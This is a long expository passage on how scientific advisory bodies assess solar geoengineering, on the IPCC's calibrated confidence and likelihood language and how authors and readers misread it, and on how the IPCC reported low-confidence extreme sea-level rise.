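A recommendation against deployment is easier to defend than a numerical comparison, but it still places the burden of proof on those who want to intervene, which is sensible while the alternative is tolerable. The 2015 committee wanted scientists to document intended and unintended effects on the Earth system, and to demonstrate their understanding at smaller scales, before anyone considered deployment. Small experiments could meet this standard for particle chemistry, but the 2021 committee's argument about testing implies that nobody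 could ever fully meet it for regional rainfall. A government facing widespread crop failures would have to decide whether to lower the standard, without guidance from either committee on how far.

### Conditional findings

A conditional finding has the form "if X happens, then Y" and gives no probability for X. The IPCC used one in 2013 when it found that solar geoengineering, "if realizable", could substantially offset a global temperature rise but would change the water cycle. The phrase let climate scientists report their model results without claiming that the necessary aircraft, which nobody had built, would work.

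The Royal Society's 2025 briefing sets a more demanding condition. It reports robust evidence that "globally-coordinated" deployment could lower the average temperature and reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. A footnote defines the term as countries acting together in both hemispheres, on scientific advice and with wide international agreement, and committing themselves to continue for decades or even centuries.

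If the condition holds, the authors expect solar geoengineering to ease many but not all of the harms of climate change. Average rainfall would be lower than without it, and some regions might be worse off, but researchers cannot yet tell from the models which ones.

The outlook is worse if countries don't coordinate. If one country sprays particles only in its own hemisphere, that hemisphere cools more than the other, and the tropical rain belt shifts towards the warmer one. The climate scientist James Haywood and colleagues reported in 2013 that large volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers in Africa's Sahel region between 1900 and 2010. Models also show that spraying in one hemisphere or only near the equator could change tropical rainfall and harm people far from the country responsible.

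If countries failed to keep spraying, within one to two decades the climate would return to roughly the state it would have reached without the particles. If the particles had been masking 1°C of warming, losing them would by itself warm the planet by 0.5°C to 1°C per decade, about two to four times the recent rate. Ecosystems that could adapt to slow warming might not survive this. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that a sudden, lasting halt in a world of high emissions would cause rapid climate change. It had medium confidence that countries could avoid this by phasing out the spraying while cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide.

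This procedure lets scientists report what they know without forecasting politics, but an official still has to estimate how likely coordination is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of serious regional harm is 10% with coordination and 60% without it. If coordination is 90% likely, the overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%. If coordination is only 20% likely, the overall chance is 50%. Two officials who accept every scientific finding could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about diplomacy.

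There is little reason for optimism about the diplomacy. In 2024, governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on a Swiss proposal for an expert group to study the subject, let alone on how to run a programme for a century. The Royal Society acknowledged that individual nations might act in their own interest and said international discussions were at an early stage, but most of its detailed findings were for the coordinated case. It should have described the likely effects of a few uncoordinated cases in the same detail, since those may be the ones governments face.

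Readers also tend to leave out the condition. The headline of Harvey (2025), *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering*, continued "but not as sole climate fix". It included the briefing's point about emissions but left out its point about coordination, though the article did mention international cooperation.

### Whether assessment encourages deployment

Some critics think official bodies do harm just by taking solar geoengineering seriously. Their main worries are that politicians and companies will use the prospect of a cheap remedy as an excuse to delay cutting emissions, a problem often called moral hazard, and that funded research creates a group of scientists, firms and officials with an interest in using the technology. Social scientists who criticised the 2021 report argued that it made stratospheric spraying look legitimate.

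The committees accepted that these risks exist. The 2015 committee thought moral hazard might already have discouraged research, but judged that the dangers of climate change now appeared to outweigh it, provided the research was well designed and governed. It gave no estimate of either risk. The 2021 committee warned that others could use a research programme to undermine emission cuts or build support for deployment.

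Most of the direct evidence on moral hazard comes from surveys and experiments with members of the public, and it is mildly reassuring. Legal Planet's *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (2021) notes that in most studies, people who learn about solar geoengineering become more supportive of cutting emissions, though the results are early and not decisive. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, people who had read about stratospheric particles bought more carbon offsets than people who had not. A plausible explanation is that the idea alarmed them. However, critics worry mainly about governments and oil companies, which may respond quite differently from volunteers in an experiment.

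The history of emissions also doesn't show whether discussing solar geoengineering weakens efforts to cut them. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 350 parts per million around 1990 to 420 in 2021, and for much of that period few official bodies discussed solar geoengineering. Avoiding the subject did not lead to deep cuts, but emissions might still have fallen faster later on if nobody had raised it.

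Research funding gives some reason to doubt that assessing geoengineering leads inevitably to deployment. In 2009 the Royal Society asked the British government for about £10 million a year over ten years for geoengineering research, including carbon removal. According to the National Academies' 2021 report, European governments together spent about $20 million on solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2018, and the US government spent about $7 million. The National Academies committee proposed spending $100 million to $200 million over five years, which would still have been less than 2% of the federal budget for global change research. The United States had not set up the programme by the end of 2025.

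Britain has moved faster. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects, five of which planned outdoor experiments. The Royal Society's briefing came months later, so it cannot have led to this funding, but the earlier assessments may have made such funding easier to defend.

Official bodies can also do harm by keeping quiet. If a country started spraying on its own, other governments would need to detect it and work out the consequences. If a climate disaster created sudden public pressure to act, ministers would have to choose among methods that nobody had examined properly. The 2015 committee gave both possibilities as reasons for research. These reasons seem more persuasive than the surveys because they apply even to a government that never intends to use the technology.

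Bodies can reduce the side effects by presenting their conclusions carefully. The 2021 committee tried to do this, but scientists still criticised the *New York Times* for implying that the committee had endorsed geoengineering. The committee had recommended studying the technology without advocating its use, and journalists can easily lose that distinction in a short news story.

### Conditions for stopping research

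The 2021 committee's main protection against a slide towards deployment was the "exit ramp", a plan made in advance for ending a project or a whole line of research. The committee wanted regular reviews of the physical, social and political risks, with the option to stop work that proved unacceptably dangerous. It was also concerned that researchers and funding agencies come to expect renewal, so a method can keep receiving money after it has stopped producing useful answers or the public has rejected it.

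The committee suggested three ways to make it easier to stop projects. A funder could give each project a fixed term and renew it only if the researchers met agreed milestones. It could warn researchers that funding would end in a year unless they achieved certain objectives, which would give staff time to make other plans. Or it could require programme managers to close their weakest projects every year. Applicants would know the rules before they applied. The committee preferred reviews by a body that oversees several kinds of research, since it could compare approaches.

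The milestones would need careful wording. A normal engineering project makes progress when its device works better, but this programme was supposed to find out whether the technology deserved further attention. A team that showed its method would disrupt the monsoon would have done its job, even though its project should then probably end. Forcing one project to close each year has a different weakness, because it wastes knowledge if every project in a small programme is useful.

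The committee mostly proposed procedures and left others to decide what result should end the research. It did not say, for example, how much ozone loss in a model would be too much. Atmospheric scientists later drew up a more specific plan for brightening marine clouds, with six checkpoints. If the work proved technically infeasible or socially unacceptable at any checkpoint, the researchers would redirect or stop it.

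A stopping rule also binds only those who have agreed to it. A US programme could end all its work on stratospheric particles while a private company or another government carried on. The committee also wanted to limit the risks from the experiments, so it wanted outdoor releases to happen only when laboratories, models and natural events could not provide the data. Each release would have to be much smaller than emissions that people already accept, such as those from fireworks or commercial aircraft.

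Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of reflective material from a balloon. In 2021 its independent advisory committee recommended suspending a test flight of the equipment in Sweden until the team had consulted the public more widely, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. No one had found the flight physically dangerous. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

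## How the IPCC words its confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses calibrated language, a short list of words and phrases that it has defined in advance. It does this because hundreds of authors from different countries and disciplines write each report, and they would not all mean the same thing by "probably". In 2013, for example, it used one of these defined terms when it reported "medium confidence" in the cooling effect of stratospheric particles.

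*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the two current scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence is a qualitative rating of a finding, based on the evidence for it and how far experts agree. Each likelihood term stands for a stated range of probability. IPCC authors can rate their confidence in most findings, but they are supposed to use a likelihood term only when they can support a probability.

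### From evidence to confidence

Suppose a team of authors wants to report that droughts in a region have become longer. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research agree. Ten papers that all analyse the same rain gauges would count for less than separate studies of rain gauges, tree rings and satellite images.

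The team then rates agreement among scientists in general, not just among the authors, as low, medium or high. Agreement can be low even if the published results are consistent, for example when there are only three small studies and specialists do not trust the method.

Finally, the team combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams can give the same pair of ratings different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two ratings instead of a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also wanted authors to report findings of low or very low confidence only for "areas of major concern" and to explain why they included them.

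Each important finding needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and how the authors judged it. The note also suggests that authors each write down their own estimate of the uncertainty before they discuss it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

### When to give a probability

What the team reports next depends on how much it knows about the quantity in question.

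| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood, or nobody can measure them | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
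| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Most questions about the ceiling of an untried technology would belong in the top row. The likelihood terms are for the last three rows.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
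| More likely than not | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". In everyday English, though, calling something "likely" usually implies that it is not almost certain. Authors may use "about as likely as not" only if they have grounds for a probability near one half, not to express a lack of knowledge. The note encourages them to give exact numbers instead of words when they can.

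The scale can help readers follow a conclusion from one report to the next. The IPCC judged it likely in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and very likely in 2007. In 2013 it said human influence was extremely likely to have been the dominant cause. By 2021 it described human influence on warming as "unequivocal", in line with the note's advice to state findings as facts when the evidence is overwhelming. The exact claim changed a little each time, but the IPCC's certainty clearly grew.

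### A finding from the Sixth Assessment

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In its Sixth Assessment (2021), the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end.

The evidence came from the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and comparisons between climate models and observations. These lines of evidence are at least partly independent and gave broadly consistent results, so they fit the note's description of robust evidence. The estimates also agreed well enough to justify high confidence in most of the result. Because the evidence could be combined into a probability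 distribution, the assessment could also use likelihood terms.

"Likely" here means at least a 66% chance that the true value is between 2.5°C and 4°C. If the remaining probability is split evenly, there is about a 17% chance that it is above 4°C. In the same way, the very likely range leaves about a 5% chance that it is above 5°C.

The IPCC had only medium confidence in that upper limit because it could not rule out values above 5°C. Under a strict reading of the note, it should not have attached a probability to the limit, since that requires high confidence. Doing so was still sensible, because readers would have learned less about the most dangerous part of the range without an upper limit, and the limit would have looked as solid as the lower one without the words "medium confidence". But the IPCC did not say how much larger than 5% the chance of exceeding the limit might be.

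The finding also shows that the words convey little without the numbers. In 2013, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for the same quantity, also with high confidence. The new range is half as wide, but the IPCC used the same two calibrated terms for both.

### "Low confidence" in a "likely" outcome

Suppose a region becomes drier in 80% of the runs of a climate model. On its own, this result would make drying "likely". But if the model simulates the region's storms badly and nobody has tried another model, the IPCC would have low confidence in the 80%. Similarly, someone might give a 50% chance of heads both for an ordinary coin and for a bent one that nobody has tossed, but ten tosses could easily change the estimate for the bent coin and would hardly change the one for the ordinary coin.

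So a finding can call an outcome likely with low confidence without contradicting itself, although the note discourages authors from publishing such findings. Some published findings do pair a likelihood term with medium confidence. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, used one in a survey, which described average warming of more than 1.5°C over 2016–2035 as very unlikely, with medium confidence.

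Such sentences confuse readers because in ordinary speech both phrases express how sure the speaker is. "Likely, with low confidence" sounds like "probably, but I doubt it". People can also take low confidence in a claim as evidence that the claim is false. For example, the Sixth Assessment reported low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones because the records were too poor to show whether the number had risen or fallen. An official could easily misread this as reassurance that a rise was improbable.

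### How the scheme changed between 2000 and 2010

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000. They defined levels of confidence as probabilities, with "high confidence" meaning a 67% to 95% chance that a finding was correct. In the 2005 version, it meant about an 8 in 10 chance. Since 2010, it has had no numerical definition. "High confidence" therefore means different things in the 2001, 2007 and 2013 reports.

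The IPCC's *Annex A* describes how the three working groups used the 2005 scheme differently. Working Group I, on the physical climate, relied mainly on likelihood. Working Group II, on impacts, used both confidence and likelihood, while Working Group III, on cutting emissions, used only the ratings of evidence and agreement. This is partly because physicists can estimate likelihood by running a model many times, while the future price of a solar panel, for example, depends on what governments and companies decide.

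In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after journalists and scientists had found errors in the 2007 report. The council criticised Working Group II for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. Its best-known example was the statement that by 2020 yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50%. Because the statement said only that yields "could" fall by "up to" half in "some countries", almost any harvest would be consistent with it, and authors could be very confident in it without knowing much.

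The council wanted every working group to rate its evidence and agreement, and to explain how it reached its ratings. It recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and no longer using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. The 2010 note adopted most of this and removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

Since that change, nobody can check whether enough of the IPCC's high-confidence findings turn out to be correct, because the note does not specify how many should. Likelihood terms can be checked, at least in principle. If the IPCC calls 100 future outcomes likely and only 40 happen, it has been overconfident.

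### How readers and authors interpret the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands the likelihood terms. In an experiment they published in 2009, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. A larger study in 2014 included more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Some participants could look up the terms in the IPCC's table, while others saw the numerical range beside the word in each sentence.

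Readers in both studies tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. Letting them consult the table did not solve the problem. Printing the range in the sentence helped, though many answers still fell outside it. The IPCC could easily print the ranges this way, but in the Sixth Assessment's summaries it still defined the terms in footnotes.

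Scientists who write IPCC reports also have trouble with these terms, which makes the problem more worrying. In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were writing the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. Of those invited by email, 346 opened the survey, although many skipped questions. Respondents saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence, and gave the range of probabilities they thought each combination represented. They did this once for the terms alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports.

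| Combination | Answers within the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Of the 111 authors who identified with a single discipline, 29% gave no answer within the official range in eight attempts. The scoring was strict enough that an answer of 60% to 80% for "likely" counted as wrong, even though most of it was within the range. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain the result, because the average answer for "very unlikely" was about 16 percentage points wide, while the official range is only 10 points wide.

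When the survey combined a likelihood term with medium confidence, the probabilities the authors gave moved towards 50% and their ranges widened. The note defines "likely" as 66% to 100% whatever the level of confidence, so the authors were treating confidence as part of the probability.

Kause and colleagues also asked what level of confidence the authors would assign to seven combinations of evidence and agreement. The confidence they assigned mostly rose with both, and slightly more with evidence. The note prescribes not assigning a level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% declined to assign one in that case. The format may have encouraged people to pick an answer, but the result still matters here because evidence and agreement would usually both be low in an assessment of a speculative technology.

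Familiarity with the scheme varied by discipline. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the note always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered this question, so the 81% figure is imprecise. In a written comment, one author called the scales unsuitable for fields in which experts hold rival perspectives and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

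### How often authors use each term

IPCC authors rely much more on confidence terms than they used to. In *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Janzwood analysed the special reports of 2018 and 2019 on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice, and found that the use of these terms continued to grow, as it had in earlier reports. In 2023 Romain Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 statements with a confidence level from the Sixth Assessment's reports.

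Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the terms in Working Group I's 2013 report. The average level of confidence was medium, and the average likelihood term was "likely" or its opposite, "unlikely". The researchers considered this language too cautious for a subject on which scientists agree about the main points. The averages don't support that judgment, because a long report on the physical climate covers many details that are uncertain even though the main conclusion is not.

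High-confidence findings have also become more common since the first report in 1990, according to work that Kause and colleagues cite. The science has certainly improved, but authors may also be leaving out weaker findings, as the note advises for most low-confidence findings. This is probably harmless for climate change as a whole, but a report on molecular manufacturing or a new kind of pathogen that followed the same advice could omit most of what officials had asked about.

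### The undefined relation between the scales

The survey answers reflect a gap in the guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", but they did not explain how to combine it with a likelihood. The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich made this criticism in 2017, as did Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill in 2017 and 2018.

There are at least two ways to understand the combination. On one view, the likelihood is what the models imply and the confidence is how far to trust them, so a reader should adjust the probability. If a model gives an 80% chance of drying, and the reader thinks there is an even chance that the model is useless (which would make drying as likely as not), the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%. This is just below the threshold for "likely", and the survey showed the same kind of shift towards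 50%.

On the other view, the authors already allow for the models' weaknesses when they choose a likelihood term, so a reader who lowers the probability again would count the same doubts twice.

In a single table of its 2013 temperature projections, the IPCC expressed doubt through both the likelihood and the confidence ratings. It called the range containing the middle 90% of model results only "likely", partly because the models might share errors. For the middle of this century, it also rated its confidence as medium. Readers cannot tell how much of the doubt is already included in "likely" and how much remains.

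Janzwood's interviews suggest that IPCC authors disagree about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of the interviews, some authors regarded the scales as interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

The gap also makes it hard to combine findings. Suppose a dam will fail only if three independent events happen, and the IPCC calls each of them likely. The chance that all three happen is at least 0.66³, or 29%, and at most 100%. An engineer can therefore calculate limits, which show that three likely events may be unlikely to all happen. If the IPCC had instead given high, medium and medium confidence, there would be no rule for calculating even these limits.

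Bradley, Helgeson and Hill proposed attaching confidence to ranges of probability. For a single event, authors would give several ranges, each containing the one before. In an invented example, they might say with low confidence that the chance of a reservoir running dry is 20–30%, with medium confidence that it is 10–45%, and with high confidence that it is 5–65%. A city deciding whether to buy a spare pump could use the narrowest range. If a million people depended on the reservoir for drinking water, the city should use the widest range and prepare for a chance as high as 65%.

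This repair gives confidence a clear meaning and a use. It also fits how people normally make estimates, since anyone can be more confident of a wider range. Kause and colleagues thought their results conflicted with it, because authors gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But in the survey the evidence became weaker for the same likelihood term, whereas the proposal widens the range on the same evidence.

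The practical objections are more serious. Authors who struggle to agree on one range for a finding would have to agree on three. Somebody would also have to decide which level of confidence suits each decision, and that depends on how much risk the government is willing to take.

A less ambitious repair would be to simplify the scheme, as Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 note, and her colleagues suggested in 2017. Fewer scales would give authors fewer chances to confuse them. An even smaller change would be for authors to state, whenever they give both a confidence level and a likelihood, whether the likelihood already allows for their doubts about the models. Readers would then know whether to adjust the probability, though this would not help them combine findings.

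### The guidance in the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC did not update the note for its Sixth Assessment, and the Seventh still uses the 2010 version. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for participants in two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026, cites the note as the source of the confidence scale. Jim Skea chairs the IPCC, but the organisation has not reviewed or endorsed the paper.

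Skea and colleagues suggested borrowing from GRADE, a system for rating evidence that is best known from medicine. They did not propose replacing either scale. GRADE's users ask whether the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, and whether researchers have left unfavourable results unpublished. These questions are more specific than the note's "type, amount, quality, and consistency", so two teams would be more likely to reach the same rating.

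*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, develops a similar idea for studies that measure the effects of past climate policies. One co-author, Michael Mastrandrea, was the lead author of the 2010 note. The team argues that the present scheme often produces ratings based on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. They would base confidence on systematic reviews, which search the literature and select studies by rules set in advance. This should work well for carbon taxes, which dozens of countries have tried, but it offers little for a technology that nobody has used, because there are no results to review.

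The workshop paper also lists assigning confidence or likelihood ratings among the things AI cannot do, partly on the grounds that language models tend to be overconfident. Lacombe and colleagues found this in 2023, when the best model they tested matched the IPCC's ratings only 47% of the time, but those models are now several generations old. A better argument is that a rating is supposed to be the authors' own judgement, which they can defend to reviewers. The guidance for the IPCC's special report on cities takes this approach, forbidding authors to use AI to draw scientific conclusions.

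Participants in one of the workshops, on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, recommended that the IPCC widen what it counts as evidence beyond scientific, technical and economic information (IPCC, 2026). If governments accepted this, authors would need to know how to rate the quality and consistency of, say, a community's oral history of floods. The 2010 note contains no advice on that, and the published recommendations do not include a new scale.

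The IPCC does not seem close to changing its guidance. It is supposed to review its general principles and procedures every five years, and a review is due. Governments meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 postponed it to future sessions, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026) reported. In October they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the Seventh Assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Experts had until 2 October to comment on the first draft of Working Group I's report, so any new definitions would now reach its authors after they had rated many of their findings.

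## Reporting severe outcomes that cannot be ruled out

Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should publish low-confidence findings only on subjects of major concern. Sea-level rise is one of these, because the worst outcomes depend on ice sheets that nobody can yet model well.

Greenland holds enough ice to raise global sea level by 7.4 metres, and West Antarctica enough for another 5.3, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). West Antarctica is the bigger worry because most of its ice rests on rock below sea level. Floating ice shelves around its edge hold back its glaciers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy these shelves, and that nobody could tell whether the models of the time were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

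The IPCC's first three assessments, from 1990 to 2001, judged a major loss of Antarctic ice within a century to be unlikely or very unlikely. Their tables of projected sea level left out rapid ice loss (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023, *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*).

### The Fourth Assessment's missing ice

By 2007 some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up in ways the models could not explain. The IPCC dropped its earlier reassuring verdict and declined to estimate the likelihood of faster ice loss. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes this change partly to the new information and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how they worked together.

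The IPCC (2007) summary still gave a range for sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, under a heading that excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist on the German delegation, broke the range down by source on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists (2007). In the scenario with the highest emissions, the best estimates were 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming water and 12 from glaciers outside the two ice sheets. Snowfall and melting on the ice sheets subtracted 3, and faster ice flow added 3, for a total of 40. The figure for ice flow was based on the extra loss seen between 1993 and 2003 continuing at the same rate all century. The range therefore included some faster ice flow but no further acceleration.

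In the chapter behind the summary, the IPCC (2007) tried two other assumptions. If the speed-up was a temporary adjustment, the total would be 2 centimetres lower. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres. The IPCC could not say which assumption was most likely, and it warned in the summary that it could not exclude larger values. *21st century global changes*, a section of the IPCC's synthesis report for the same assessment, stated more bluntly that the upper values were not upper bounds.

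Many journalists took 59 centimetres as the new maximum anyway. The 2001 report had given a maximum of 88, so articles announced that the IPCC had cut its projection, and some treated this as good news. Rahmstorf pointed out that the two numbers were not comparable. The 88 included an allowance for uncertain ice flow in Greenland, ran to 2100 and came from a wider statistical interval. Three years later, Pravettoni (2010) still wrote in *Global sea-level rise* that sea level "will vary from 18 cm to 59 cm by 2100", and mentioned the missing ice only in the next sentence. The chart in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* was better because it extended the IPCC's bar upwards in a paler colour to allow for the ice sheets.

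The German delegation had proposed removing faster ice flow from the table entirely and discussing it in the text, so that readers would know exactly what was missing. The proposal found no support, partly because recalculating the numbers would have taken too long. The change would have made the table more consistent, but it would also have slightly lowered the headline range and left the most dangerous process just as easy to overlook.

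Kopp and colleagues think that some users may have planned only for the partial range. More careful readers noticed the warning. The British government's 2009 assessment, for example, compared its high-end scenario with the IPCC's range plus the extra allowance for ice. It recommended using high-end scenarios for contingency planning and for deciding what to monitor.

### The Fifth Assessment's caveat

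In 2013 the IPCC went back to giving likely ranges for sea level rise, including 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions. By then it could include some acceleration of the ice. It said that only a collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the rise substantially above the range, and it had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

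The IPCC repeated this caveat in the chapter and in the summary's main table. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four of the teams tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. The other three seem to have recognised the danger independently.

The regional teams also misread the range itself. As with its temperature projections that year, the IPCC had called the middle 90% of the model results only "likely", meaning that there was about a one-third chance of a result outside the range. Four of the five teams treated it as a 90% range and the fifth as at least 66%. Suppose a town builds a sea wall for a rise of 98 centimetres, the top of the range. If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two ends, the chance of a higher sea is about 17% under the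 IPCC's intended meaning, but 5% under the one most teams adopted.

### The Sixth Assessment's separate projections

A 2016 study in *Nature* suggested that crumbling ice cliffs could set off a runaway retreat in Antarctica, bringing forward ice losses that scientists had expected to take centuries. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it may leave a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff then collapses and exposes another, possibly taller, behind it. Quanta Magazine (2025) called the study a bombshell, but glaciologists disagreed about whether this would happen on a large scale.

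For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC calculated several probability distributions for sea level, using different methods for the ice sheets, and combined them into two sets. It had medium confidence in the set based on two large comparisons of ice-sheet models. It had low confidence in the other set, which also included results from a single model in which ice cliffs collapse and from a study based on experts' estimates.

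The IPCC combined the methods by taking the lowest and highest values across them. If one method gave 60 to 90 centimetres and another gave 70 to 160, the combined range would be 60 to 160. The result is called a probability box, and its width reflects both the disagreement between methods and the uncertainty within each one. With this approach, the IPCC doesn't have to decide how much weight each method deserves.

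The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives a likely sea-level rise by 2100 of 28 to 55 centimetres with very low emissions and 63 to 101 centimetres with very high emissions. It then states that the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, with very high emissions. A dashed curve on the summary's sea-level graph shows this possibility by following the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections. The IPCC attached no likelihood to the curve.

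The curve comes with a storyline, a physically consistent account of how the outcome could happen. In a much warmer world, ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than projected. The ice behind them begins to retreat abruptly in many places, and Greenland also loses ice faster than expected. Together, these processes could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

| Assessment | Rise by 2100, very high emissions | Meaning of the range | Beyond the range |
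|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 26–59 cm (for the 2090s) | Middle 90% of model results, with no likelihood | 10–20 cm more if ice flow increases with warming; larger values possible |
| Fifth (2013) | 52–98 cm | Likely (about a two-thirds chance) | Up to several tenths of a metre more, with medium confidence |
| Sixth (2021) | 63–101 cm | Likely (at least about a two-thirds chance), with medium confidence | Approaching 2 m, with low confidence |

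The three assessments measure the rise from slightly different starting dates, but this changes the numbers by only a few centimetres.

The IPCC classes the storyline as a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome, which it defines as one whose probability is "low or not well known". The ice-sheet outcome fits this definition mainly because its probability is not well known. The label is misleading because an official who reads only the label will think scientists have found the outcome improbable. A separate category for unknown probabilities would have avoided this.

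The storyline also leaves a large gap between low and very high emissions, the only two cases for which the IPCC had enough research to make low-confidence projections. Current policies point to emissions within that gap. The unstable processes seem to add relatively little under low emissions, but nobody could say, even with low confidence, how much warming would make them a major factor.

### A procedure for other assessments

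Other bodies could copy most of what the IPCC did in 2021. It first stated the range that good evidence supports, keeping it separate from speculation about extremes. It then named the process that could push the outcome beyond that range. Researchers can test a claim about ice cliffs, but a general warning about surprises would give them nothing to investigate. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues modelled Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that its cliffs may be less vulnerable this century than the 2016 study implied. The IPCC can now reconsider that part of the storyline without starting again.

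Next, the advisory body describes how the process would unfold and which signs would show that it had begun. In West Antarctica, satellites could detect the break-up of a large ice shelf and a lasting acceleration of the glaciers behind it. A city could build a modest sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and agree in advance which observations would trigger the extension. The plan works only if the signs appear early enough for the city to finish the extension, so the advisory body should also estimate how much warning there would be.

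Finally, they keep the outcome in the summary. Readers largely missed the caveat in the Fifth Assessment, which suggests that a sentence is not enough and that the outcome needs its own number or a line on the main graph. The IPCC kept the dashed curve in the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report. The Seventh should do the same, according to a 2026 paper that the campaign group ICCI summarises in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026).

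### Whether readers use low-confidence figures well

One objection to reporting a low-confidence figure is that officials will either ignore it or treat it as a forecast. The reception of the 2007 and 2013 reports supports the worry that they will ignore it. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* finds that the Fifth Assessment's projections closely match observations since 2007. But a good match over the first years is a weak reason to ignore the extremes, because an ice-sheet collapse would mostly affect sea level later in the century.

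There is less evidence that readers mistake extreme figures for forecasts, but some scientists have worried about it. An early draft of Maryland's 2018 assessment put both its better-supported projections and its higher, less certain ones in tables. The scientists moved the higher ones into the text because they feared readers would not notice the difference in confidence. California's scientists included an extreme scenario in their table, without a probability. The state's 2018 guidance then recommended using it for projects that can tolerate very little risk. This was sensible, but an engineer who receives only the resulting wall height may never learn that the scientists did not assign the scenario a probability.

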